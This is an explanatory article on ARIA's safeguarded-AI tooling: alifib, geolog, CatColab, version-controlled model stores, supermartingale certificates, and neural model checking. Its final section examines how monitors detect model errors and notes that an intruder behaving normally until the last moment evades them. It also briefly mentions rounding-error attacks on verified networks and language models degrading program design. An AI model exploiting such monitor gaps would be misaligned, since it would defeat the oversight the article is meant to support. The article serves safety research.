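Textbooks show this as a series of pictures in which one box moves around the other, and readers have to fill in the movement between pictures.

In alifib a box needs at least one wire on each side, so the two boxes have wires that stand for doing nothing. The rules for adding and removing those wires are cells in a separate file. The user states the claim with two parts missing, one that turns "a b" into "b a" and one that turns "b a" back into "a b". The user then fills each gap with a three-dimensional diagram by clicking through the available moves, and the kernel checks every movement the textbook leaves out.

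Homotopy.io, an older proof assistant from Jamie Vicary and colleagues, also runs in a browser and lets people build proofs by manipulating diagrams of many dimensions. It removes "do nothing" steps automatically but records sliding one box past another as a move. Alifib ignores the order of independent boxes, as in the two routes from "a b a b", but requires explicit rules for doing nothing. Homotopy.io is a tool for proofs about higher categories, whereas Hadzihasanovic also wants people to write and run programs in alifib.

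Every set of cells in alifib also describes a geometric shape, and the software can count the shape's holes. In the two-letter example, swap is a square with a on two opposite sides and b on the other two, and gluing the matching sides together gives the surface of a doughnut. A hole can be a sign that a definition lacks a law. Category theorists have a weaker and a stronger definition of equivalence between two objects, and the stronger one adds two laws about how the parts fit together. Alifib finds a two-dimensional hole in the shape for the weaker definition and none in the shape for the stronger one.

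### What a verified run leaves open

A verified diagram of a run covers only that run. The diagram from "a b a b" to "b b a a" does not prove that every word ends up sorted, and a diagram of one year without a dry tank would not limit the chance of a dry year. The village tank's danger score does limit that chance, and alifib could record the sums behind it. At levels one to nine, after multiplying out the fractions, they all reduce to 9 + 81 = 90. But the theorem that turns those sums into a limit for the year is about random processes, and somebody would have to express it in alifib first. None of Hadzihasanovic's examples involves probability or continuous change.

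The rules can also be wrong. If a typo changed the output of swap to "b b", the kernel would still accept the rule, because both sides would still be paths from the point to itself. The kernel would then verify every run, even though some letters would change.

Hadzihasanovic writes that the programme is concerned more with what a system did than with what it was meant to do. But a water company's pump controller runs on an ordinary chip, so if an engineer models it in alifib, the verified run shows only what the model did. To check the controller itself, somebody would have to record its steps and rebuild them as a diagram, and the recording might be faulty. ARIA raises the same problem in its May thesis, where it says that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Alifib cannot yet replace the controller because it lacks input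 and output, which are to come with a separate "strategy language" that Hadzihasanovic is designing with Wessel de Weijer.

The kernel also depends on the compiler and processor. A person who reads the kernel might find an error in its code, but would not find a fault in either of these. A second, independent checker reduces this risk, but alifib does not appear to have one yet.

### The categorical core

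Alifib came out of the "categorical core", the software layer that Azimuth expected Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others to build. No software called the categorical core has appeared, and Hadzihasanovic does not use the term when he describes alifib. The core has probably become at least two projects, since Lynch has been working on another language, geolog. In *An introduction to the geolog project* (April 2026), Lynch presented it as the work of several researchers in the programme, with "some controversial theses".

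Geolog is for stating facts and the axioms they must satisfy. Its early prototype, Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026), is public, and according to its documentation, Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the prototype. A user can enter three pipes, from a to b, b to c and c to d, and an axiom that routes can be joined end to end. The prototype then works out all six routes.

The prototype's main demonstration has a problem that alifib's approach avoids. It stores runs of Petri nets as evidence that one arrangement of tokens can lead to another. Geolog has no built-in notion of a run, so the demonstration defines one with nine axioms. These require every token a transition produces to go somewhere, but they don't stop it from going to two places. In the example net, a transition moves one token from A to B. Firing it once would therefore count as proof that one token in A can become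 two tokens in B, which is impossible. One or two more axioms would fix this.

The same mistake could not happen with a wire in alifib, because a wire ends in only one place. Petri nets would still be awkward in alifib, because wires in a diagram have an order and tokens in a net do not. The programmer would need cells like swap to let tokens pass one another.

Alifib and geolog may yet share parts. Obsidian Systems (2026), a software company that works on geolog, has published a copy of the notes from a design meeting on 21 April. The participants wanted geolog to store proofs that two expressions are equal, because finding them again can take a lot of computation. A stored proof would be a list of the rules used, and the notes include the question of whether this might be "a truncated version of alifib".

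The link to DOTS is less clear, although Baez described the core and DOTS as two parts of one plan. Alifib's cells could probably represent the squares of a double category. Swap already has the right shape, with a as a loose arrow and b as a tight one. But no published example builds a DOTS system in alifib, not even one as small as the room and its thermostat.

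## CatColab and the plan for storing models

CatColab is an open-source, browser-based editor for formal models. The Topos Institute builds it for people who know their own subject but have never studied category theory, an aim Patterson (2024) stated in *CatColab* when he announced the software to other category theorists.

A CatColab document is a notebook that mixes ordinary text with formal statements. Before writing anything formal, users must choose a *logic*, a small modelling language for one kind of diagram. Causal loop diagrams show what pushes what up or down. Stock and flow diagrams track quantities, such as the number of people infected, and the flows between them. Other logics cover Petri nets and database schemas, which describe a database's tables and how they are linked. Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the project's home page, explains that the software keeps a model strictly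 separate from its *analyses*, such as simulations and searches for patterns.

### Foxes, rabbits and grass

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) uses a causal loop diagram with two variables and two links:

Prey → Predator, with sign + ("feeds")

Predator → Prey, with sign − ("eats")

More prey leads to more predators, and more predators lead to fewer prey. The sign of a chain of links is the product of their signs, so a trip round this loop gives + × − = −, and a rise in prey eventually works against itself. CatColab can search a larger diagram for such loops. It can also turn the diagram into equations:

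rate of change of prey = prey × (g − e × predators)

rate of change of predators = predators × (f × prey − d)

The diagram fixes the signs in front of e and f, and the user supplies the parameter values. With g = 0.5, e = 0.02, f = 0.01 and d = 0.3, the populations stay constant if they start at 30 prey and 25 predators. From any other starting point, they rise and fall in turn.

The user can then import this model twice into a bigger one, with grass as the prey and rabbits as the predator in one copy, and rabbits as the prey and foxes as the predator in the other. Because both copies refer to the same rabbits, the bigger model has three variables and four links. It has no direct link between foxes and grass, but the path from foxes through rabbits to grass has sign − × − = +, so more foxes means more grass. In DOTS, this way of joining models is variable sharing.

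CatColab checks very little here. Every link has to run from one variable to another and carry a sign, but a user who wrote that rabbits eat foxes would get no error.

Database schemas allow stricter checks. Patterson's *Changing the frame* (2026), a post in the programme's notebook, works with American flight records in three tables. A ticket covers a whole itinerary, a "market" covers one direction of it, and a coupon covers a single flight. Each coupon has a link to its market and another to its ticket, and each market has a link to its ticket. Going from a coupon to its market and then to that market's ticket should lead to the same place as going to the ticket directly:

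coupon → market → ticket = coupon → ticket

Once the user adds this equation to the schema, a type checker tests it on the data. If the equation holds, the direct link is redundant, so the user can delete that column and have the software compute it when needed. Language models turned out to be good at suggesting such constraints. Many of their suggestions passed this check, though some failed.

The post argues that AI makes strict languages more necessary, because a language model asked to change a program tends to take the easiest route and gradually muddles the program's design. It also acknowledges that most people prefer spreadsheets and general-purpose programming languages, where they can always find some way to carry on. It therefore proposes making the rules strict but easy to change. For instance, a user might want to move each airport's city and country, which the flight tables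 repeat many times, to a new table of airports without rewriting the data by hand. The demonstrations work, but the technology behind them is still in development, and CatColab's home page lists such migrations as a future feature.

### Double theories

Each logic in CatColab is a *double theory*, a double category that lists the vocabulary of one modelling language. Its objects are the kinds of thing a model may contain, its loose arrows are the kinds of link, and its tight arrows are operations on things. DOTS also uses double categories, but their objects are the interfaces of systems.

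The double theory for causal loop diagrams has one object, "variable", and two loose arrows, + and −, with the rule that − followed by − is +. The theory for schemas has two objects, "table" and "data type". It has a loose arrow from tables to tables and another from tables to data types, but none from data types to tables. A user can therefore give a ticket a price but cannot draw a link from a price to a ticket.

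A model has a set of things for each kind of thing and a set of links for each kind of link, and it must follow the rules for combining links. In DOTS, a model is a lax functor from the double theory to a double category of sets. Programmers can write the code for editing, checking and joining models once and use it for every theory of the same type.

The simplest double theories, which Patterson calls *discrete* in slides for the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories*, have no operations. The theory of Petri nets needs an operation that puts several places in one list, because the transition "start repair" uses a broken pump and a free technician together. This is why CatColab could join causal loop diagrams before it could join Petri nets.

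Someone still has to program the analyses for each logic. The latest release begins to change this by making systems of polynomial differential equations a logic of their own. A user can define the sine and cosine functions by two equations, sin′ = cos and cos′ = −sin, and import them into another model that needs a regular oscillation. Topos eventually wants users to choose which equations a diagram represents.

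### Releases and funding

Topos names each release after a slightly larger bird than the last.

| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hummingbird | October 2024 | First public version |
| 0.2 Wren | February 2025 | Diagrams of partial differential equations, solved by outside software |
| 0.3 and 0.4 Robin | By January 2026 | Petri nets, with simulations and reachability checks; joining models in discrete theories |
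| 0.5 Sandpiper | March 2026 | Joining Petri nets at shared places |
| 0.6 Starling | June 2026 | Joining models in every logic; polynomial differential equations; a history of edits |

The version Topos demonstrated at the programme's Bristol meeting in August 2025 came before most of these features. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) also announced an experimental import of nets from Petrinaut, HASH's editor. CatColab's nets are plain, so they presumably can't represent the data, rates and equations on a Petrinaut token. CatColab can simulate its nets with random firing times, but the release posts describe no way to state a limit on a probability or to store a certificate.

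ARIA pays for part of this work, but neither side has published how much. *Changing the frame* lists the programme as a supporter of CatColab, and Baez wrote that ARIA largely funds Topos's British branch. Topos Institute's *Team* page also credits private donors and American government agencies, including DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The team is small, and Topos advertised for its first full-time software engineers in May 2025 (*Growing the Topos tech team*). A copy of the *CatColab* code includes a warning not to store anything critical or sensitive in it.

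### What the storage has to do

The infrastructure track is responsible for storing models that several people and many AI agents edit. Programmers normally keep text files in Git, which compares files line by line. If the village tank's pump rate and capacity are on the same line, and one person changes the rate while another changes the capacity, Git reports a conflict even though the changes are compatible. Git also misses incompatible changes made on lines far apart.

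In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA set out what it wants instead:

- The store holds models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so that a program can ask for "the pump's success rate" without searching text.
- Merging works on those objects. When two versions clash, the software names the rule they break. It also keeps abandoned attempts, so that people can see how a result came about.
- A write can require a proof, which the store checks before accepting it. Adding a fact should not mean checking everything again.
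- Many checks run at once, close to the AI model that proposes the steps.
- Each agent edits its own local copy, and the copies exchange changes later, so no agent has to wait for another.

In its 2025 call for the software, ARIA also asked for encryption, control over who may read or change each model, and counterexamples when a check fails.

A separate problem is deciding what to store. Early slides on the site LocalCharts proposed keeping versions only of the "source of truth", such as a model that somebody wrote or a diagram of how smaller models fit together. Software would recompute everything else from that and save the results for reuse. Recomputing a proof would be wasteful if an AI took days to find it, though the slides point out that a random search can be repeated exactly if its random seed is stored.

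### Merging two copies of the tank

Since release 0.4, CatColab has kept its notebooks in Automerge, a software library from the research lab Ink & Switch. Automerge is a *replicated data structure*, meaning that people can edit separate copies without a central server and the copies will still end up the same. It gives every change a unique identifier and records which earlier changes its author had seen. Each copy of a document is a set of changes, and merging two copies means taking the union of their sets, so the result doesn't depend on the order of merging or on whether a change arrives twice. A fixed rule computes the document from the set, so copies with the same changes show the same document.

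Suppose two agents start from the same model of the village tank. The first has new records and lowers the pump's rate from 0.9 to 0.89. The second changes the period in the specification from one year to three, because engineers will now inspect the tank less often. They edited different parts, so Automerge keeps both changes.

Now suppose one agent changes the pump's rate to 0.89 and the other changes it to 0.92. Automerge picks one value by comparing the identifiers of the two changes, so every copy ends up with the same value, and programs can still read the other. But the identifiers don't show which agent had the better records, so a person or another program has to decide that. A language with unknown probabilities would also make it possible to record that the rate lies between 0.89 and 0.92 and prove the limit for the whole range.

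Deletions can cause problems even when the agents edit different entries. If one agent deletes rabbits from the food web while another adds a link from rabbits to hawks, the merged notebook contains a link whose source is missing. A type checker can detect this, but it cannot determine whether the model should include rabbits.

The tank's first merge has a worse problem, although Automerge reported no conflict. Before merging, each agent could prove that its own version met the limit, which is 10 in a million. The danger score gives these upper limits on the chance of a dry tank:

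| Version | Pump's rate | Period | Upper limit on the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | One year | 2 in a million |
| First agent | 0.89 | One year | 5.7 in a million |
| Second agent | 0.9 | Three years | 6 in a million |
| Merged | 0.89 | Three years | 17 in a million |

The true chance in the merged version is about 15 in a million, so a better proof would not help. Both agents' work was correct, but the result breaks the specification.

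Agents can keep a rule without consulting one another only if merging two versions that obey it always gives a version that obeys it. This is true of "every link has a sign" but not of "the tank almost never runs dry". ARIA wants agents to have local copies and wants every stored theorem to be true. It can have both if each theorem is tied to the exact version of the model it is about, because each agent's proof then remains valid for that agent's version. The merged version would still have no proof, so the system would need a way to keep it out of use until it had one. ARIA's thesis does not explain how that would work.

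When agents only add things to a model, category theory offers a way to merge their versions by meaning. The operation is gluing, which also joins models in CatColab. If one agent adds hawks and two links to the food web, and another adds owls and two links, gluing the versions along the original gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 variables and 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 links. If both agents add hawks independently, the glued model has two hawk variables until somebody declares them to be the same. ARIA asked for gluing operations on double categories that run fast on graphics chips.

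### Who is building it

In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the infrastructure and the interfaces. The teams were first to collect requirements from the theory teams. ARIA planned a review after a year, around June 2026, but has not published the outcome. In August 2026 its programme page listed the theory teams but no infrastructure teams, so what follows comes mostly from the infrastructure teams themselves. *Tenfold*, Ink & Switch's announcement that it had joined the programme, names three partners: HASH, Topos and Cyrus Omar's University of Michigan group, which develops the Hazel programming environment.

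Automerge already works and predates the programme. HASH has released parts of its own platform separately, including hgres, a typed store for graph data. HASH says these parts closely match ARIA's list of requirements, but it had been building them for years for other purposes.

GAIOS, the platform meant to bring the programme's tools together, was at an earlier stage when Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* described it in November 2025. The lab is adapting it from Patchwork, its research prototype for version control of every kind of document. By then the lab had shown CatColab running inside Patchwork. A component called Keyhive controls who may open each document, but its encryption was unfinished. The lab's existing server sometimes timed out when documents were large or very active, a serious weakness in a store for many agents. The lab was developing a replacement, Subduction, that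 sends each copy only the pieces it lacks. In July 2026 the lab presented a new version of Patchwork.

Geolog, the language for facts and axioms that Lynch and others are designing, may be the closest thing to the store ARIA described. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Project Notes* (2026) describes a public prototype that has Git-like commits and never overwrites old data. According to an assessment on Obsidian Systems' code server, the prototype handles only toy examples and lacks transactions, which make a group of changes succeed or fail together. Without them, a store cannot guarantee that a model and its proof are saved together.

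The rest is a plan, described in *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a funding page on Manifund. The page lists Ink & Switch's three goals: GAIOS, a version of Geolog that combines Automerge with the theory teams' mathematics, and Clearcut, a set of collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians. The lab thinks the programme will probably not meet all its goals, but argues that the parts will be useful anyway. Manifund, a charity that funds such projects, agreed to support the lab with an interest-free loan.

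ARIA meant to judge the infrastructure by how well it implements the theory, but the reference definition that should contain the theory is not public. Meanwhile, the teams have built tools that would be useful with any modelling language. If the infrastructure contracts began on schedule in June 2025, they will end around September 2027.

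## Stating requirements and checking that they hold

The store ARIA has in mind would accept a change to a model only if the change came with a valid proof. The language must therefore let people write requirements that software can read and record proofs that software can check quickly. Several theory-track teams are working on these problems, and one has tested its method against commercial tools.

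### Requirements about time

Engineers often state requirements in *temporal logic*, which combines statements about a single moment, such as "the tank is empty", with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". A water company might require that the tank always holds some water, or that whenever the alarm sounds, a technician eventually arrives. Chip designers already write requirements for circuits in a language based on this logic.

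Each of these statements is either true or false of one complete history. A probabilistic version limits the probability of histories that violate the statement, and these limits can be nested. For example, a company could require that, with at least 99.9% probability, every alarm has at least a 95% chance of bringing a technician within two hours. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked only for comparisons between probabilities at different times, and said the language "may" support a richer logic. Its May 2026 thesis names probabilistic temporal logic as one of two ways to write a specification.

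The logic is precise, but it is easy to write the wrong requirement in it. For example, a requirement that a technician eventually arrives after every alarm sets no deadline, so it holds even if the technician arrives 80 years later. It also holds if the alarm's wire is cut, because it only covers what happens after an alarm sounds.

The other way is Dalrymple's comparison with doing nothing, which ARIA has kept. This comparison involves two histories, but ordinary temporal logic describes only one at a time. One solution is to treat two copies of the model as a single system, with the AI controller only in the first copy. Ordinary temporal logic can then express "somebody is harmed in the first copy and not in the second".

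As Dalrymple specified, both copies have to receive the same chance events. Suppose storms flood a village in 30% of years, whatever the controller does. If both copies get the same weather, the controller never causes a flood. If each copy draws its own weather, the first floods and the second stays dry in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of years, and under the specification all of those floods count as caused by the controller. Pairing the copies also makes the model much bigger, turning the village tank's 11 levels into 121 pairs of levels.

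### A reserve that must not run out

Suppose a reserve of cash or stored water rises by one unit at each step with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. It starts at ten units and must never reach zero. Its size has no upper limit, so nobody can check every state one by one.

Give a reserve of n units the score (2/3)^n. The score is 1 at zero and shrinks as the reserve grows. From any n above zero, the average score one step later is

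0.6 × (2/3)^(n+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(n−1) = (2/3)^n × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^n

so the score does not grow on average. Now stop the process if the reserve ever reaches zero. After any number of steps T, the average score is still the starting score, (2/3)^10. Every history that has reached zero contributes a score of 1 to that average, and the others contribute something positive. Therefore

P(the reserve has reached zero by step T) ≤ (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017

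Since T can be arbitrarily large, the chance of ever running out is at most about 1.7%. To get this bound below one in 100,000, the reserve would have to start at 29.

Mathematicians call a random quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*, and a score that proves a requirement in this way is a *supermartingale certificate*. The tank's danger score was not quite a supermartingale because its average rose slightly whenever the tank was full, so its guarantee covered a year rather than all time.

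The same score also works if the chance of rising, p, is larger than 0.6. The average score after one step is then the current score multiplied by

(2/3)p + (3/2)(1 − p) = 3/2 − (5/6)p

which is at most 1 whenever p is 0.6 or more. As with the tank, p can also vary from step to step, as long as it never drops below 0.6. One proof therefore covers a whole class of models, as ARIA asked. The same check handles a credal set by testing its extreme members.

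| Chance of rising | Score multiplied on average by | True chance of running out from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.917 | 0.02% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.59 | 1.008 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.083 | 100% |

At 0.59 the true risk is only slightly higher, but the certificate stops working. A valid certificate would need a new score, (41/59)^n. At 0.5 no score works, because the reserve is certain to run out eventually.

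### Things that must keep happening

"Every alarm gets an answer" is harder to check than "never reach zero", because no single moment can show that an alarm will never be answered. The usual method translates the requirement into a small machine that tracks the history. For the alarm, the machine has two states, "waiting" and "clear". An alarm moves it to "waiting", and the technician's arrival moves it back. The requirement fails only if the machine gets stuck in "waiting", so if "waiting" recurs forever, "clear" must too. Every requirement in linear temporal logic can be reduced to a list of such if-then conditions.

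Suppose the technician arrives in any given hour with probability 0.25, and "waiting" scores 4 while "clear" scores 0. After an hour of waiting, the average score is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, which is one less than before. The score cannot go below zero, so it cannot keep falling by one on average, and each wait therefore ends with probability 1. The score may rise again when the next alarm sounds, because the rules allow any rise from a "clear" state.

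*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first certificates of this kind for all such requirements, which specialists call *omega-regular*. These certificates prove that a requirement holds with probability 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), by the same three researchers, added bounds on the probability for cases where success is not certain. It relies on the fact that deleting the first thousand hours of a history doesn't change whether something keeps happening forever. A proof can therefore have two parts. A score like the reserve's limits the chance of ever leaving a safe region, and a score like the technician's shows that the requirement holds for any run that stays inside it. For instance, if the reserve pays the technician, who quits when it is empty, then with probability at least 98% every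 alarm gets an answer.

Some systems that met their requirements had no such certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) shows why with the example of a casino. A gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. Once in debt, the gambler can borrow without limit, but the coin is then biased towards the casino. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will end up in debt forever.

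The answer is yes. Say the biased coin wins 40% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for the reserve, a gambler who has just fallen $1 into debt gets out with probability 2/3 and stays in debt forever with probability 1/3. A solvent gambler always falls back into debt, because any fortune eventually runs out when betting on a fair coin. The chance of getting out at least k times is therefore (2/3)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

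But no score like the technician's exists here. Such a score has to fall by a fixed amount on average at every solvent step, which is possible only if the average number of solvent steps is finite, and with a fair coin it is infinite. Abate and Ichtchenko solve this by splitting the proof into two parts, much like the proof two paragraphs above. The first part shows that a run reaches a certain region with probability 1, and the second shows that it then has a reasonable chance of staying there. Both parts use existing types of certificate.

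Their method is the first *complete* one for these requirements, provided that one can number the system's states 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the system meets a requirement with probability 1, a certificate exists. If the probability is lower, certificates exist for limits as close to the true value as one likes. The reserve and the casino qualify, but a system whose temperature can be any real number does not. Completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists, and a person or program still has to find it.

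### Training a network to find the score

The right score for a real system may have no simple formula, but a neural network can represent it. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues tried this on computer hardware in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which ARIA partly funded.

One of their examples is a buffer that fills from zero packets to seven and then empties again. It must be both full and empty infinitely often. A score for the first requirement, that the buffer be full infinitely often, is a countdown to the next time it is full. The score is 8 when the buffer is empty, 1 when it is full, and 14 one tick later. If the buffer never became full again, the countdown would have to keep falling forever, which a whole number above zero cannot do.

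For each circuit, the method has three steps:

1. It runs the circuit many times from random states, alongside a machine that looks for violations.
2. It trains a small network until the score falls wherever it should on every recorded step. A few errors are not acceptable here, as they would be in most machine learning.
3. It rounds the network's weights to whole numbers and asks an automatic constraint solver whether any possible step of the circuit breaks the rule. If the solver proves that none does, the score is a valid certificate. Otherwise the offending step goes into the training data and the process repeats.

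The solver considers a single step from any state, so it never has to follow the circuit through a long run. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. The researchers made 194 tasks by varying the size of ten common circuit designs, and gave each tool up to five hours per task:

| Tool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Best commercial tool | 156 |
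| nuXmv (academic) | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 |

A second commercial tool solved none. Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed a second round after the solver found a mistake. The neural method needed less than eight minutes per task to solve as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. The solver's check took up most of that time, so it was slower than finding the certificate but much faster than solving the whole problem directly.

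On one design, a video-display circuit, training got stuck every time, and the neural method solved none of the ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved all ten. The neural method also took minutes on a simple data-transmission circuit that the other tools finished in under a second. The 194 test cases were variants of ten designs, a narrower test than 194 separate designs would be. Giacobbe and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that the results may not carry over to other circuits.

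The circuits involve no probabilities. For random systems, researchers have trained networks as certificates for simpler requirements, such as reaching a target while avoiding a danger. But Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) write in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that no method yet learns such certificates for the full omega-regular class. They propose using reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards.

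Reinforcement learning already produces a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount, say 0.9. If every step in the target region earns 1, a controller that stays there forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. A controller that is certain to arrive in three steps has a value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and one that will arrive in two has 8.1. Subtracting the value from the maximum of 10 gives a score that falls from 2.71 to 1.9 as the controller gets closer. Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards and a limit on the average waiting time, this score is a valid certificate.

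They tested the idea on a slippery maze of 20 by 20 squares, where a move goes the intended way only two times in three. For each of eight requirements, they took one controller that always met it and one that did not. The certificates passed the check for all eight good controllers and failed for all eight bad ones, including one that succeeded 83% of the time. PRISM, the established checker, gave the same result in every case.

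The maze is small enough for PRISM to handle without a certificate, and the researchers calculated the values exactly instead of learning them. A continuous system would be a harder test because a network can only approximate the value function. An approximation error should make the check fail rather than produce a false proof, but the check could fail very often.

Time can be continuous as well, as it is in the nets with random fluctuation. Let the reserve drift upwards at rate μ with noise of size σ, so that dx = μ dt + σ dB. In ordinary calculus, a score V changes at rate μV′. Random motion adds a second term, and the average rate is

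μV′(x) + ½σ²V″(x)

For the score e^(−θx), this is never positive as long as θ is at most 2μ/σ². The reserve has an average drift of 0.2 per step and a variance of 0.96, so the largest such θ is about 0.417. The chance that a reserve starting at ten runs out is then at most 1.6%, close to the earlier figure. Without the second term, any θ would pass, and one could "prove" that the risk is as small as one likes. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) gives this difference in the calculus as a reason a separate method is needed. It also rejects planning for the worst case, because this gives weight to histories that have probability zero.

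### Logic with degrees

The system being checked can also be a neural network. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead an ARIA project on "quantitative predicate logic" as a foundation for verified machine learning. In ordinary logic a requirement is either true or false, which gives a network in training no information about how to improve. A quantitative logic gives each requirement a number instead.

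Suppose a network sets the pump's speed, and must choose at least 0.8 when the tank is low and at most 0.2 when it is nearly full. If it chooses 0.95 and 0.3, it meets the first requirement with 0.15 to spare and misses the second by 0.1. Treating "and" as the sum of these margins gives +0.05, which looks like success. Adding only the shortfalls gives 0.1, and that total is zero exactly when the network meets both requirements. The meaning of "and" therefore has to suit the proof as well as the training. "For every water level" is harder still, because training uses only a sample of levels and the proof has to cover them all.

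A proof usually treats a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) cites research by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showing that an attacker can exploit those rounding errors to fool a network that a verifier has approved. The hardware method avoids this problem for its certificates because the solver checks the same whole-number weights that the final score uses.

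Matteo Capucci's project addresses the problem that specifications are written in many different logics. According to the description Baez quotes, it studies how a system's logic relates to the system's parts and to its maps to other systems.

The simplified tank with levels "empty", "low" and "fine" is a sound abstraction, so every run of the detailed tank maps to one of its runs. The simplified tank may also have runs that the detailed tank lacks, such as one that refills it within an hour. A claim about every run therefore carries over from the simplified model to the detailed one, but a claim that something is possible may not. A shared language would need rules like this for each logic, so that an AI agent could not move a claim to a model where it no longer holds.

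Capucci's work with Myers on combining certificates, including Lyapunov functions, is one part of such a theory. It does not yet cover probabilities, so it cannot combine the certificates that Giacobbe and Abate's teams produce.

### ULTIMATE, which links models without translating them

Radu Calinescu's team at the University of York has built a framework, ULTIMATE, that leaves each model in its own notation instead of giving them all a common foundation. It uses existing methods of *probabilistic model checking*, the kind of exact calculation that PRISM does. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) introduces ULTIMATE as a way to analyse Markov chains in discrete and continuous time, Markov decision processes and stochastic games together. The team's running example, a robot that helps a person get dressed, requires four models that depend on one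 another.

ULTIMATE links two models by checking a property of one and using the resulting number as a parameter in the other. Some parameters come from outside all the models, and ULTIMATE infers those from data. If the dependencies run in only one direction, it can check the models in order. If they form a loop, no model in the loop can be checked first, so ULTIMATE uses a separate algorithm.

An invented example shows what such an algorithm has to find. Two pumps share a village's demand, so each one works harder while the other is down. A pump is down 5% of the time while the other is running and 25% of the time while the other is down. If x and y are the two pumps' overall shares of downtime, then

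x = 0.05 + 0.2y and y = 0.05 + 0.2x

Both equations hold only when x = y = 0.0625. A program could solve them directly, or it could start from a guess of zero and update both numbers repeatedly, which gives 0.05, 0.06, 0.062 and so on.

Passing single numbers between models loses some information. The village has no water when both pumps are down. Multiplying the shares of time each pump is down gives 0.4%, but one pump's failure makes the other's more likely, and the true figure is 0.0625 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Calculating it requires a model that contains both pumps. A common foundation like DOTS keeps the joint behaviour by construction, but the model to check is much larger.

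People who rely on a probabilistic model checker also have to trust more software than people given a certificate such as (2/3)^n, which anyone can check with a small program. A model checker normally returns a probability, and anyone who doubts it has to run the whole calculation again.

ULTIMATE has the advantage that it works now, with model types engineers already use, and its users don't have to wait for a reference definition. It may be all that many engineers need for questions about one part of a system at a time. A paper describing it appeared under a new title, *Verification of Multi Model Stochastic Systems*, at a leading software engineering conference in April 2026.

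### The gap between model and world

The reserve's certificate, like the tank's, is only as reliable as its model. ARIA has three replies to this objection, and each can be tested on the reserve.

ARIA's first reply is to prove the requirement for a class of models, as the reserve's certificate does. But a class defined by a range of numbers covers only errors in those numbers. If a burst pipe has a one in 1,000 chance of emptying the whole reserve at each step, this is certain to happen eventually, and being more cautious about the 0.6 would not have revealed it. The class would cover this failure only if someone had thought to include sudden losses.

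Monitoring could catch what the modellers missed. In its May thesis, ARIA asks for software that checks whether incoming observations fit the model and flags anomalies that may affect safety.

A monitor takes time to detect a change, however. Suppose the true chance of rising has dropped to 0.5, and the monitor sounds an alarm if it counts 50 rises or fewer in 100 steps. It will miss the change 46% of the time. A reserve that started at ten units has a 32% chance of running out in those 100 steps, so in many cases the alarm would come too late. A stricter monitor would be faster but would raise more false alarms, and this one already raises one in about 3% of periods when nothing is wrong. A larger reserve helps much more, since one that starts at 30 units has only about a 0.3% chance of running out within 100 steps.

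Monitoring works well when a system changes slowly and has a large safety margin. It offers little protection against a burst pipe or, more importantly for cybersecurity, an intruder who behaves normally until the last moment.

The third reply is that people will audit the specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This could work well for errors inside the model, since a program could easily find the history in which the alarm never sounds and show it to the company, which can decide whether it is acceptable. Omissions are harder to catch. A tool that explores the model will not find a pipe missing from it, although an AI that knows about water systems might suggest one.

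ARIA says that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain and the evidence is mixed, verification may have to show only that a model is consistent, not that it is correct. A power grid is an intermediate case, because engineers understand the cables well but the customers less well.

ARIA says the human interface will have succeeded if a small team can reliably audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents. One could test this by planting errors in a world model, such as a missing pipe, and counting how many the auditors find. The thesis does not set a target for how many they should find.
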